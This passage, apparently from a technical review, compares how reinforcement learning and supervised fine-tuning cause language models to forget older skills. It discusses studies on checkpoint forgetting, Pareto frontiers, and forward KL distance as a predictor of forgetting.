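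Qin and colleagues gave the model several attempts at each problem and called it mastered if every attempt succeeded. When they checked mastered problems again later, 269 of 1,275 checks (21%) had both successes and failures. Several attempts give a more precise success rate than Li and colleagues' single answer, but the 21% could still be largely due to chance. With eight attempts, the usual number in the study, a model with a constant 97% chance of solving a problem would fail at least once in about 22% of checks.

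Qin and colleagues provide better evidence by using a control group. Starting from the same checkpoint, they returned the same mastered problems to training either immediately or after 5, 10, 20 or 40 steps. The model could still solve more of them when review came early, and the gap grew with the delay. Both groups had 16 attempts per problem, so luck should have affected them equally. However, some of the gap may come from the extra practice that early review provides, not only from forgetting during the delay.

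To reduce this forgetting, ReMind keeps a queue of mastered problems and regularly puts some back into the training batches for new attempts. These reviewed problems made up about 2% of the training prompts and replaced other problems, so they didn't increase the number of attempts per step. Average accuracy on eight image-and-text benchmarks was 57.88% for the starting model, 60.25% after ordinary GRPO, and 64.06% with ReMind.

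### A hundred checkpoints of a search agent

The same question arises for agents, models that act over several turns by searching, running code or giving commands to a simulated environment. *Agentic-OPD* (Bian, Gong and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO in five domains: answering questions with a search tool, solving mathematics problems with Python, shopping on simulated web pages, and doing simple science experiments and household tasks. In the search domain, it saved 100 checkpoints, one every five steps.

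The final search checkpoint solved 2,808 validation tasks, but 4,553 had each been solved by at least three checkpoints. It therefore failed at least 1,745, or 38%, of those 4,553 tasks. Bian and colleagues also found that, in each of the other domains, all the checkpoints together solved more tasks than the best single checkpoint.

With 100 checkpoints, requiring three successes removes isolated lucky answers but leaves most of the noise. If the model had a 5% chance of solving a task at every checkpoint and the attempts were independent, the task would meet the requirement 88% of the time, and the final checkpoint would fail it 95% of the time. Bian and colleagues used greedy decoding with one answer per checkpoint, so they can't distinguish such tasks from ones the model had solved reliably and then lost. The gap in the search domain widened during training, but the set of tasks solved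 at least once can only grow as checkpoints are added.

Bian and colleagues then tried to train one model to solve the problems that different checkpoints had solved. They started from the checkpoint with the best validation score and treated all the saved checkpoints as possible teachers. Each round, their method selects the teacher that solves the most tasks the current model misses, giving extra weight to tasks that earlier rounds left unsolved. The model and the teacher both attempt a set of training problems. Where the teacher succeeds more often, training moves the model's token probabilities towards the teacher's on the model's own failed attempts. This is a form of on-policy distillation. A teacher can therefore help with particular tasks even if its overall score is lower than the model's.

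| Domain and model | Starting model | After GRPO | After consolidation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, Qwen2.5-3B | 26.0 | 35.6 | 38.4 |
| Search, Qwen2.5-7B | 29.6 | 38.8 | 46.2 |
| Search, Qwen3-4B | 28.0 | 47.8 | 50.4 |
| Mathematics with Python, Qwen2.5-3B | 18.9 | 26.1 | 32.1 |
| Web shopping, Qwen2.5-3B | 6.5 | 71.8 | 75.0 |
| Science experiments, Qwen2.5-3B | 4.8 | 14.4 | 18.0 |
| Household tasks, Qwen2.5-3B | 19.5 | 88.5 | 91.0 |

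All seven averages improved, but the model may have learned something new from the additional training rather than recovered forgotten skills. Bian and colleagues did not report a run that put the same effort into more GRPO. The nearest comparison, which alternates merging checkpoints with further RL, came within half a point of their method on their two search tests. Temporal sampling came within 0.8 points, but it needs several models to answer each question.

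The recovery was incomplete. On 2,000 validation questions, consolidation led Qwen3-4B to solve 60 that it had previously missed and to miss 45 that it had previously solved. If gains and losses were equally likely, a difference this large would arise about one time in six. Bian and colleagues also selected this checkpoint for its score on the same questions, which may have inflated the gain. Each of the 60 had been solved by at least one earlier checkpoint, but with 100 checkpoints to choose from, this is weak evidence that the model was recovering old solutions.

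The method also takes a lot of compute because it discards most of what the models write. If a tenth of the model's attempts pass the filters, each one used for training requires generating about 20 attempts, half of them by the teacher.

### Other skills during a long run

A long RL run can also weaken skills outside the domain it trains on. In *Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning*, Singh, Singha and colleagues (2025) trained each model on one of three domains: programming questions, GSM8K word problems or commonsense questions. They used three RL methods, PPO, GRPO and REINFORCE (an older policy-gradient method). They tracked trace length and tested each model on the two domains it had not trained on.

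Traces first grew longer as accuracy improved, then became shorter while accuracy on the training task levelled off. Singh and colleagues report that performance on the other two domains began to fall rapidly once traces started to shorten, and fell further as training continued. They suggest using trace length as a signal for when to stop training.

The evidence for this is thin. The paper shows the decline only in a graph, without repeated runs or an estimate of chance variation. It also lists the size of one model as 7 billion parameters in the set-up and 23 billion in the results. Trace length changed with the amount of training, so the experiment can't show whether shorter reasoning caused the losses or both came from training for too long. If the pattern holds, a developer who watched only the training task would see a stable score while the model got worse at everything else the researchers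 tested.

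## Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning compared at equal new skill

Singh and colleagues' runs suggest that RL can weaken skills it does not train. To find out whether SFT does more damage, researchers have to compare the two at equal new skill, because stronger training usually makes a model both learn more and lose more. The invented runs below show why.

| Run | New task | Older tasks |
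|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 30 | 64 |
| SFT, low learning rate | 50 | 62 |
| SFT, high learning rate | 60 | 55 |
| SFT, too many passes | 58 | 52 |
| RL | 60 | 63 |

When both methods reach 60 on the new task, SFT has lost nine points of prior performance and RL has lost one. The low-rate SFT run lost only two points, but it also learned ten points less than the RL run, so comparing losses alone makes RL seem to have almost no advantage. The SFT run with too many passes can be ignored because the high-rate run beats it on both scores. The runs that remain after such eliminations form a Pareto frontier, the best trade-offs found with that method. Comparing the two methods' frontiers makes it less likely that one badly chosen setting decides the result.

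### Many settings for one small model

Shenfeld and colleagues (ICLR 2026) drew such frontiers for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They trained it separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and requests that call for a software tool, using the same prompts for SFT and RL. The RL runs used GRPO with a success-or-failure reward and no KL penalty. The researchers measured older skills with six benchmarks covering everyday scenes, common falsehoods, general knowledge, instruction following, pronoun resolution and programming.

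Shenfeld and colleagues list settings in their preprint that allow up to 80 combinations for SFT and ten for RL. They kept the runs within two points of each frontier and fitted a curve through them. Picking the best of many runs makes a method look better, and SFT had more combinations to pick from, so this procedure should have favoured SFT if it favoured either.

On all three tasks, the RL models' scores on the older benchmarks barely changed as accuracy on the new task rose, while the SFT models' scores fell. In chemistry and tool use, the SFT models kept some of their older skills while accuracy on the new task was modest, then lost them quickly as it approached its highest values. SFT did worst in mathematics, where even a small gain on the new task came with a sharp drop in the older scores.

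The SFT targets may explain part of that difference. The mathematics targets were long traces from DeepSeek-R1, and the chemistry targets were answers from GPT-4o, an ordinary chat model. Luo and colleagues found that models of about this size can get worse at mathematics after training on several thousand R1 traces, so a three-billion-parameter model is a hard test for SFT on long traces. Shenfeld and colleagues found the same trade-off in 7B and 14B models, but they repeated only the chemistry SFT runs, so their results don't show whether the mathematics losses would shrink in a larger model.

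They also checked whether SFT had only changed how the models wrote their answers. They fed random Wikipedia paragraphs to an RL model and an SFT model with similar accuracy on the new task, and compared which paragraphs each model represented as close neighbours. On a scale where 1 means the same neighbours as in the starting model, the RL model scored 0.94 and the SFT model 0.56. SFT had therefore changed how the model processed text unrelated to the new task, although a changed representation does not prove that the model lost a skill.

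### Three new tasks and four chat models

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on Llama and Qwen chat models with one to eight billion parameters. Each model was trained on one of three tasks: following instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU), or Countdown, a number puzzle like the one Sheikh used. The SFT targets were correct responses from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The loss is the average fall in accuracy across five tests: the other two tasks, a mathematics test and two safety tests. The table gives the loss in percentage points for the two larger models, and a negative loss means average accuracy rose.

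| Model and new task | SFT, gained / lost | GRPO, gained / lost |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, instructions | 25.2 / 27.8 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, knowledge | 11.1 / 38.5 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instructions | 24.2 / 5.6 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, knowledge | 9.4 / 14.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Countdown | 10.4 / 29.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

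These are single settings, so the new skill is not always equal. In three of the six rows, the comparison still favors GRPO because the model learned more and lost less than with SFT. The new skill is most closely matched for the Qwen model trained on general knowledge, where the gains differ by one point and the losses by more than 14. On instruction following, SFT taught both models about seven points more than GRPO did, which may explain some of its extra loss. For Qwen, that extra loss was only 5.4 points, so this row is weak evidence about which method is better at equal skill.

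Chen and colleagues also tried SFT on the starting model's own correct answers, sampled once before training. Even when this method matched RL's gain on the new skill, it reduced performance on the other tasks more than RL did.

### Does mathematics training carry over to other skills?

Both studies measured what a model loses while it learns. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) also tested whether training on mathematics alone can improve a model's other abilities. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 mathematics examples in three ways. Two models were trained with SFT on correct responses from Qwen3-32B, one using responses written in thinking mode, which include long traces, and the other using responses written with thinking off. The third was trained with GRPO and a reward for correct answers.

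The table shows accuracy in percent. The group averages are recalculated from the individual test scores because two of the printed averages for other reasoning do not match those scores.

| Test | Starting model | SFT, thinking | SFT, no thinking | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mathematics, four tests** | 27.7 | 49.8 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| **Other reasoning, four tests** | 30.2 | 45.3 | 44.1 | 51.0 |
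| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 69.3 | 65.4 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
| **Non-reasoning, four tests** | 45.7 | 21.1 | 29.0 | 53.2 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| Conversation (CoQA) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 28.2 |
| Spotting false claims (HaluEval) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |

The thinking SFT model and the GRPO model ended four points apart in mathematics, so their new skill was nearly equal. On the non-reasoning tests, the SFT model lost 24.6 points and the GRPO model gained 7.5. The comparison uses only one run of each kind, but the gap on these tests is far larger than the gap in mathematics.

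Some of this probably comes from the form of the answers. HaluEval answers are normally yes or no, so a score of 2.3% is much worse than guessing and suggests that the model rarely gave an answer in a form the test could accept. The starting model's 10.7% on ACPBench looks like a similar problem, and all three kinds of training raised that score above 65%. Without ACPBench, the thinking SFT model averaged 37.5% on other reasoning, less than a point above the starting model, while the GRPO model averaged 46.2%. The programming scores are therefore a better measure of what carried over. GRPO training on mathematics raised them by about 11 points, while both SFT models' scores fell.

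Before these runs, Huan and colleagues had surveyed more than 20 released reasoning models. They divided the average relative change on the non-reasoning tests by the average relative change in mathematics:

$$\mathrm{TI}_{\text{non}} = 100 \times \frac{\Delta R_{\text{non}}}{\Delta R_{\text{math}}}.$$

A result above zero means the other skills improved along with mathematics. Models trained with RL scored consistently higher on this index, and many SFT models fell below zero. Harmon and colleagues found no clear division between the methods in their own set of released models. Released models differ in their data and starting points as well as their training method, so neither survey alone can establish whether the training method causes the difference.

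The index can also mislead. In the controlled runs, the no-thinking SFT model had a smaller average relative loss than the thinking one (45% compared with 65%) but a much worse score (−250 compared with −41). This happened because the index divides by the gain in mathematics, and the no-thinking model had learned little. GRPO's positive score of 29 is fragile because about 88% of the improvement behind it came from CoQA, where the starting score was so low that a rise of 18 points counts as a relative gain of 182%.

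### Drift inside the model and in its choice of words

Huan and colleagues then measured how far training had moved each model. As a model reads a prompt, every layer produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. The researchers reduced these states to the two directions in which they varied most, averaged the position over prompts and layers, and calculated the distance between the positions before and after training:

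$$d = \lVert \mathbf{z}^{\text{trained}} - \mathbf{z}^{\text{start}} \rVert_2.$$

| Training | Mathematics prompts | Other reasoning prompts | Non-reasoning prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, thinking | 19.2 | 6.7 | 38.2 |
| SFT, no thinking | 21.4 | 10.9 | 113.7 |
| GRPO | 8.5 | 3.5 | 36.9 |

GRPO shifted the model's hidden states least on every kind of prompt, and Huan and colleagues conclude that this stability protects general skills. The last column fits that explanation poorly. On non-reasoning prompts, GRPO and thinking SFT shifted the hidden states almost equally far, yet GRPO improved non-reasoning skills while thinking SFT more than halved the average score. No-thinking SFT shifted them three times as far as thinking SFT but lowered the score less. In these results, the distance between hidden states poorly predicts how much skill a model loses.

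Measures of the model's word choices separated the methods more clearly. On IFEval prompts, the KL divergence from the starting model was 0.019 after GRPO and 0.283 after no-thinking SFT. On MATH-500 prompts, the values were 0.084 and 0.372. The SFT model had moved further from the starting model even though it had learned much less mathematics.

The researchers also took each token a trained model wrote and looked up its rank among the starting model's choices at that point. If the trained model's first choice was the starting model's fifth, the rank shift was four. The average shift was 0.98 for GRPO and 10.6 for no-thinking SFT. In one example, they asked for a resignation email with its title in double angle brackets. Fourteen tokens changed rank in the RL model's response, including an angle bracket and the word "formally". In an SFT model's response, 158 tokens changed rank, including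 "hmm", "alternatively" and several cases of "wait". A longer response has more tokens that can change, so the counts exaggerate the difference, but the example still shows reasoning habits spreading to a simple request that did not need them.

### Seven image tasks in a row

Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, compared the methods over a sequence of tasks instead of a single new one. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, which handles images and text, on seven sets of questions about images, one after another. The table gives accuracy in percent after the whole sequence. The last two rows are general tests in which the prompts asked the model to reason before answering.

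| Test | Starting model | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA (trained first) | 90.5 | 76.1 | 93.0 |
| TextVQA (trained second) | 62.8 | 55.8 | 74.8 |
| PathVQA (trained sixth) | 21.8 | 62.2 | 41.3 |
| Super-CLEVR (trained last) | 41.1 | 58.2 | 54.2 |
| Average of all seven tasks | 49.5 | 54.0 | 60.0 |
| MMMU | 52.1 | 40.1 | 54.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | 47.5 | 30.6 | 48.3 |

Both methods had raised the model's ScienceQA score to about 95%, but by the end of the seven-task sequence the SFT model had lost 19 points and the GRPO model less than three. Training on the tasks in sequence explains only part of SFT's forgetting, because MMLU-Pro still fell to 33.2% when Lai and colleagues fine-tuned the model on all seven tasks together.

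But the models did not learn the same amount in the later stages that caused the forgetting. On PathVQA, a set of questions about medical images, SFT raised accuracy by 40 points and GRPO by less than 20. GRPO may have preserved ScienceQA performance partly because it changed the model less while learning PathVQA less well. SFT's learning rate was also ten times that of the RL runs. The batches and objectives differed too, so SFT's steps were not necessarily ten times as large, but the study does not show how a lower rate would have affected SFT.

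A smaller, text-only experiment avoids the problem of unequal learning. Lai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K word problems and then on medical examination questions. The GRPO model scored 62.3% on the medical questions, compared with 58.2% for supervised fine-tuning, and 84.2% on the earlier word problems, compared with 71.3%. GRPO also scored higher on both when the training order was reversed.

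### Long traces and short answers

Of these comparisons, only the mathematics runs of Shenfeld and colleagues and the thinking run of Huan and colleagues trained the SFT model on long reasoning traces, and both comparisons found severe losses. The other SFT models learned from ordinary responses written by chat models, or from the datasets' own answers, which for image questions are usually a few words long.

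Huan and colleagues' two SFT runs give the most direct comparison of target length because both used the same questions, starting model and teacher. Training on long traces lowered non-reasoning scores more (by 24.6 points, compared with 16.6), but it also improved mathematics nearly five times as much. The experiment therefore cannot show that long traces do more harm than short solutions for the same gain. Short targets did not prevent forgetting, since the no-thinking model's instruction-following score fell just as far.

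Training a model to give short answers can itself lower accuracy. In the image sequence, accuracy on geometry problems fell from 37.7% to 20.2% after SFT, even though geometry was one of the trained tasks. With GRPO, accuracy was 38.4% when the model reasoned before answering, but 23.8% when it was trained without written reasoning. Much of SFT's loss in geometry may therefore come from learning to answer without reasoning first, which can also happen with GRPO.

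### RL runs that lose general skills

RL sometimes degrades older skills. Chen and colleagues saw a loss of 3.4 points when they used GRPO to train Llama-3.1-8B to follow instructions, and 7.7 points when they used REINFORCE. In the image study, ReMax, an RL method that compares each sampled answer with the model's most probable one, lowered the MMLU-Pro score from 47.5% to 35.4%. GRPO without a KL penalty lowered the score on POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that are not in the picture, from 86.6% to 74.2%.

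In the image study, both losses appeared only when the prompt asked for reasoning. When the models answered directly, ReMax raised MMLU-Pro scores by a point, and GRPO without the penalty raised POPE scores by more than five points. The models seem to have kept their knowledge but become less reliable in their written reasoning, a decline that testing only direct answers would not have shown.

Larger losses occurred in shopping agents. In *Continuous Context Management*, Hoy, Celik and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3 models to find and buy products on simulated web pages. Some agents received the full history of their actions, and others received only a short memory that they rewrote at each turn. A third version added distillation, which gave extra weight to actions that were assigned high probability by a frozen copy of the starting model with access to the full history. The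 table gives the share of shopping tasks completed after 100 training steps and the percentage-point change in scores on three general tests.

| Model and training | Tasks completed | MMLU-Pro | HellaSwag | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, full history | 75.8% | −2.8 | −12.2 | −3.0 |
| 4B, short memory | 24.2% | −10.1 | −13.5 | −1.0 |
| 4B, short memory and distillation | 86.7% | −1.0 | −5.6 | −0.1 |
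| 8B, full history | 80.5% | −2.6 | −2.9 | −2.5 |
| 8B, short memory | 11.7% | +1.4 | −5.6 | −0.6 |
| 8B, short memory and distillation | 57.8% | +0.1 | −2.8 | −0.4 |

The 4B agent with the full history lost 12 points on HellaSwag despite two common precautions, a KL penalty and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. Sampling noise probably doesn't explain the loss, because repeated tests of the same model varied by less than a point. But each row comes from one training run, and another run might have lost more or less.

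Among the 4B agents, the one that learned least had the largest drops on MMLU-Pro and HellaSwag, and the one that learned most had the smallest, so gaining the new skill doesn't fully explain the loss. The setting also mattered. When Hoy and colleagues trained the 8B model with its full history to carry out tasks in a Linux terminal, HellaSwag fell by only 0.2 points and MMLU-Pro rose by 1.7, though that training ran for 60 steps instead of 100.

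These agents worked with thinking switched off, so the results cover short actions and are not direct evidence about long reasoning traces. The study also has no SFT runs, and SFT might have done worse on the same shopping tasks. The results do rule out the stronger claim that RL preserves general skills by itself, so that nobody has to test for losses.

### SFT with smaller steps or fresher data

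Chen and colleagues tested whether a lower learning rate would reduce forgetting in SFT by training models on their own earlier answers at a rate of 10⁻⁵ instead of their usual 10⁻⁴. The models forgot less but did not reach the same accuracy on the new task, even after ten passes over the data instead of two. The lower rate therefore changed the trade-off between new skill and forgetting but did not improve it. The lowest rate in Shenfeld and colleagues' sweep was also 10⁻⁵, so their frontiers do not cover smaller steps with longer training.

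Changing the data worked better. In Chen and colleagues' Iterative-SFT, the model answers the training questions again at the start of each pass, then trains only on the new answers that are correct. On instruction following and general knowledge, this gave Qwen models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters accuracy similar to or higher than ordinary SFT did, with little or no forgetting. The method still uses SFT's objective, so training with that objective does not have to cause heavy forgetting.

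Data from another model can also be harmless if the starting model already works in a similar way. Zhu and colleagues' mixed SFT raised all six scores of a model that already wrote long traces, although the tests covered only the domains in the training mix. Chen and colleagues trained their models on ordinary chat responses, and their experiments don't show whether fresh answers at each pass would protect a model that is learning to write long traces for the first time, since that model would start with no long traces of its own to train on.

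## Distance from the starting model as a predictor of forgetting

Learning rate, training data and training method all affect how much a model forgets. Shenfeld and colleagues propose that a single quantity accounts for these effects, namely how far training has moved the model's answers on the new task. Write π₀ for the starting model, π for the trained model and τ for the set of new-task prompts. Their claim is that forgetting on older tasks depends on

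$$D = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\tau}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big],$$

which is forward KL averaged over those prompts. Two models with the same D should have forgotten about equally, whether SFT or RL produced them. Shenfeld and colleagues call this an empirical forgetting law, because it describes a pattern in their experiments and they have not proved it.

Unusually, D is measured using only prompts from the new task, so a developer could track it during training. Earlier researchers measured the shift on old tasks, where the forgetting happens, but a language model has too many old skills to list, and a developer often has no data for them.

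### Estimating the distance from text

Developers can estimate D the same way as Sheikh's measure B, by scoring the starting model's own answers under both models and averaging the gap in log-probability. Scoring takes one pass over the text and doesn't require generating new text. The average can be per token, as in B, or per answer.

Suppose three answers have log-probabilities of −120, −95 and −150 under the starting model and −131, −93 and −162 under the trained one. The gaps are 11, −2 and 12, so the estimated divergence is their average, 7 nats per answer (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms). The second gap is negative because the trained model gives that answer a higher probability. Single gaps can be negative even though the true divergence can't, so a small sample gives a noisy estimate.

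If the three answers contain 600 tokens in total, the same result is 21/600, or 0.035 nats per token. The two units give very different values for long traces. The model that Sheikh trained repeatedly on the same solutions had a divergence of 0.111 nats per token, which adds up to about 227 nats over 2,048 tokens, the length at which Sheikh cut off the samples. Chen and colleagues report values from 0.4 to 1,254.7, which are probably totals for whole answers. Anyone applying a safe limit from one paper to another therefore needs to check the unit and the prompts.

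### A small network with many right answers

Running RL on language models to convergence hundreds of times takes too much compute, so Shenfeld and colleagues built a small substitute called ParityMNIST from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The network is given an image of a digit and has to name any digit of the same parity. For an image of a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. Many text tasks also have very different correct responses.

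The researchers first trained a three-layer network on 500 of these digit images and 500 pictures of clothing from FashionMNIST. For each digit image, they picked one of the correct labels at random. They then trained the network further on digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothing.

One SFT version labeled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Another chose randomly between 0 and 4 for even digits and between 1 and 5 for odd digits. RL rewarded any answer with the right parity. Shenfeld and colleagues varied the learning rate, its schedule and the number of passes over the data, and kept intermediate checkpoints, which gave about 500 models per method.

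Equally accurate networks can end up at very different distances from the starting network. Suppose, for example, that for some even digit the starting network gives each even label a probability of 0.18 and each odd label 0.02. The table shows two possible results of training.

| Network | Label 0 | Each other even label | Each odd label | Right parity | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting network | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 90% | 0 |
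| Even labels stay equal | 0.198 | 0.198 | 0.002 | 99% | 0.14 |
| Label 0 dominates | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 99% | 2.01 |

Both trained networks are right 99% of the time, but the one that almost always answers 0 has moved about 14 times as far.

In the experiment, SFT caused more forgetting than RL at the same accuracy on digits, and the two SFT labellings gave different trade-offs between accuracy and forgetting. When Shenfeld and colleagues plotted forgetting against forward KL instead of accuracy, the results for all these methods fell on one curve. A quadratic fit explained 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96).

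The researchers then tried changing the distance while keeping SFT. For each image, they calculated the label probabilities closest to the starting network's that gave wrong labels a probability of zero. This keeps the correct labels in their original proportions, so in the example each even label would have a probability of 0.2. (The formula in the paper minimises forward KL, which is infinite when a wrong label's probability is zero, but letting that probability shrink towards zero leads to the same proportions.) SFT on labels drawn from these probabilities caused less forgetting than RL. This is better evidence than the curve because the researchers set the distance through the labels. Nobody can do the same calculation for a language model, which has too many possible correct answers to list.

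SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained network also matched that network on both digits and clothing, within noise. Chen and colleagues ran a similar test on language models, using answers the models generated during GRPO training. SFT on these answers produced slightly smaller gains than GRPO and slightly more forgetting. In both experiments, training on RL-generated data gave SFT most of RL's advantage.

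### Other measures of change

Shenfeld and colleagues compared forward KL with other measures on the same small networks. The table gives the R² of a quadratic fit for each.

| What changed | Measure | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities | Forward KL | 0.96 |
| | Reverse KL | 0.93 |
| | Total variation | 0.80 |
| | L2 distance | 0.56 |
| Weights | L1 distance | 0.34 |
| | L2 distance, weighted by importance to the old task | 0.58 |
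| | Spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Hidden activations | L1 distance | 0.52 |
| | L2 distance | 0.55 |

Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. L1 is the sum of the absolute changes, L2 is the straight-line distance, and the spectral norm of a change in a weight matrix is the largest factor by which that change can stretch an input.

Most of these quantities grow during training, as does forgetting, so they would show some correlation with it even if they had nothing to do with its cause. Comparing how well they predict forgetting helps to separate them. Weight changes predicted forgetting poorly even when weighted using old-task data, which is not required to compute forward KL.

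Reverse KL predicted forgetting almost as well as forward KL, and Shenfeld and colleagues give no comparable table for language models, so it is unclear whether forward KL is the better choice in practice. Reverse KL is easier to track during RL because the model already generates the necessary samples as it trains.

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, also found weight changes uninformative, this time in language models. Neither the several measures of weight change they tracked nor the loss on the new task differed noticeably between runs that forgot severely and runs that did not. Their list of warning signs does not include forward KL.

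### Unchanged weights and rounding

In 2025 Sagnik Mukherjee and colleagues argued that RL changes only a small share of a model's weights, while SFT changes most of them. Another possible explanation for RL's advantage, then, is that it leaves most of the old model alone. Shenfeld and colleagues saw the same sparse updates but traced them to bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in training. When they repeated the training with 32-bit numbers, the sparsity disappeared and the models performed identically, so RL's results did not depend on leaving weights exactly unchanged.

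*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains the rounding. A change to a bfloat16 weight is lost if it is smaller than about 1/256 of the weight's size. For a weight of 0.02, that threshold is about 0.00008. At a learning rate of 0.000001, the usual optimiser changes a weight by roughly 0.000001 per step, about 80 times too little. Many training systems keep a 32-bit copy of the weights, where small changes can build up. But the model computes with the rounded weights, so these changes have no effect until their total is large enough to alter the rounded value.

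Studies agree that RL changes fewer weights than SFT. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) finds that typically 0.6% to 18.8% of bfloat16 weights are unchanged after SFT, and 36% to 92% after RL. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) finds the same pattern whichever RL algorithm the developers used. It also reports that the number of changed weights grows as training continues, as expected if small changes accumulate.

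The learning rate explains part of the difference between the methods, because a higher rate pushes more weights past the rounding limit and RL usually runs at low rates. But rounding may not be the whole explanation. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) describes a theory in which small steps and the structure of the pretrained weights also contribute. Small steps could still help preserve old skills, even if leaving some weights exactly unchanged does not.

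### How well the relationship holds in language models

The fit is weaker for language models. Shenfeld and colleagues report an R² of 0.71 and attribute the other 29% of the variation to noise in the estimates of KL and accuracy, because the errors of the fit average zero. But the errors of an ordinary least-squares curve always average zero, so this does not show that noise is the cause. Something other than distance may explain part of that variation.

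Chen and colleagues tested the relationship on two small chat models. The table gives the estimated forward KL, followed by the average loss on older tasks in percentage points. A negative loss is an improvement.

| Model and new task | SFT on own earlier answers | SFT on another model's answers | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, instructions | 52.4 / 6.9 | 61.1 / 26.2 | 2.6 / 1.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, knowledge | 39.3 / 34.6 | 48.4 / 28.9 | 4.1 / 0.3 |
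| Llama-3.2-1B, Countdown | 796.7 / 25.3 | 1,254.7 / 24.2 | 70.6 / −0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, instructions | 25.0 / 3.0 | 47.8 / 6.2 | 1.5 / 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, knowledge | 3.0 / 14.0 | 9.2 / 11.9 | 0.4 / 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 896.1 / 19.5 | 846.6 / 29.5 | 34.9 / 0.9 |

In every row, the GRPO model moved least from the starting model and forgot least, as Shenfeld and colleagues would expect. Of the two SFT models, however, the one that moved further forgot less in four of the six rows. Over all 18 results, the correlation between distance and forgetting is 0.52, so a straight line accounts for only about 27% of the variation in forgetting.

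The relationship between forward KL and forgetting also differs across tasks. Llama moved 70.6 nats when trained on Countdown with GRPO and lost nothing, but it lost 34.6 points after moving only 39.3 nats when trained on general knowledge. Differences in answer length could explain some of this if the KL figures are totals for whole answers. Each estimate also uses only 100 examples. At best, forward KL separates RL from SFT here more reliably than it ranks SFT runs.

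A test on larger models gave mixed results. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) compares several ways of fine-tuning an 8B Llama and a 7B Qwen model on new material from two datasets. KUP covers knowledge the models mostly lacked, and BioASQ contains biomedical questions. The table gives the correlation between KL on the training material and the loss of an older skill.

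| Model and new material | Following instructions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, KUP | +0.22 | +0.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, BioASQ | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, KUP | +0.51 | +0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, BioASQ | −0.55 | −0.40 |

Each correlation is based on only a handful of fine-tuned models, so values of this size could easily arise by chance. Training on BioASQ also generally caused less forgetting than training on KUP, which left less variation to predict. The results are therefore inconclusive about whether the relationship holds.

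The same researchers found that a better predictor of which skills a model would lose was how much each skill had improved between the pretrained base model and the chat model. The skills that had improved most tended to fall most during fine-tuning. Across seven tests, the correlation was between 0.83 and 0.98 for three of the models and 0.56 for Qwen3-8B. The earlier gain and the later loss are both calculated from the chat model's score, so noise in that score inflates the correlation, but many of the changes are too large to be explained by noise. Llama's instruction-following score, for example, rose from 15.6% to 85.3% in post-training and fell to 68.1% after training on KUP.

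Fine-tuning sometimes raised a score. Qwen3-8B scored 47.4% on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, compared with 56.5% for its pretrained base. Fine-tuning on KUP raised Qwen3-8B's score to 53.9%. A single distance from the starting model can't show whether the model moved back towards its pretrained base or in a new direction, or which skills will change.

Other evidence supports a link between distance and damage. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) fine-tuned chat models on GSM8K word problems, using gentle to aggressive settings. Safety and helpfulness scores fell as KL per token grew, and helpfulness dropped consistently across models at about 0.3 nats. However, distance rose with training intensity, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

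*Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) reports a case where distance failed to predict forgetting. An SFT run and an on-policy distillation run had almost identical drift, measured by maximum mean discrepancy (0.01093 and 0.01092), but the SFT run kept 83% of its earlier performance and the distillation run kept 95%. The set-up was small, and the distance measure was not forward KL, so the result counts more against distance measures in general than against forward KL.

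Joshi and colleagues repeated one of Chen and colleagues' comparisons, training Llama-3.1-8B on general knowledge, and added an SFT run with a lower learning rate and smaller batches. Their experiments would be a demanding test of whether distance from the starting model predicts forgetting. The figures are changes in percentage points, averaged over three seeds.

| Training | New task | Older tasks |
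|---|---|---|
| SFT, rate 5 × 10⁻⁵, batches of 128 | +9.3 | −33.0 |
| SFT, rate 10⁻⁵, batches of 16 | +12.1 | +0.6 |
| GRPO | +12.0 | −1.2 |

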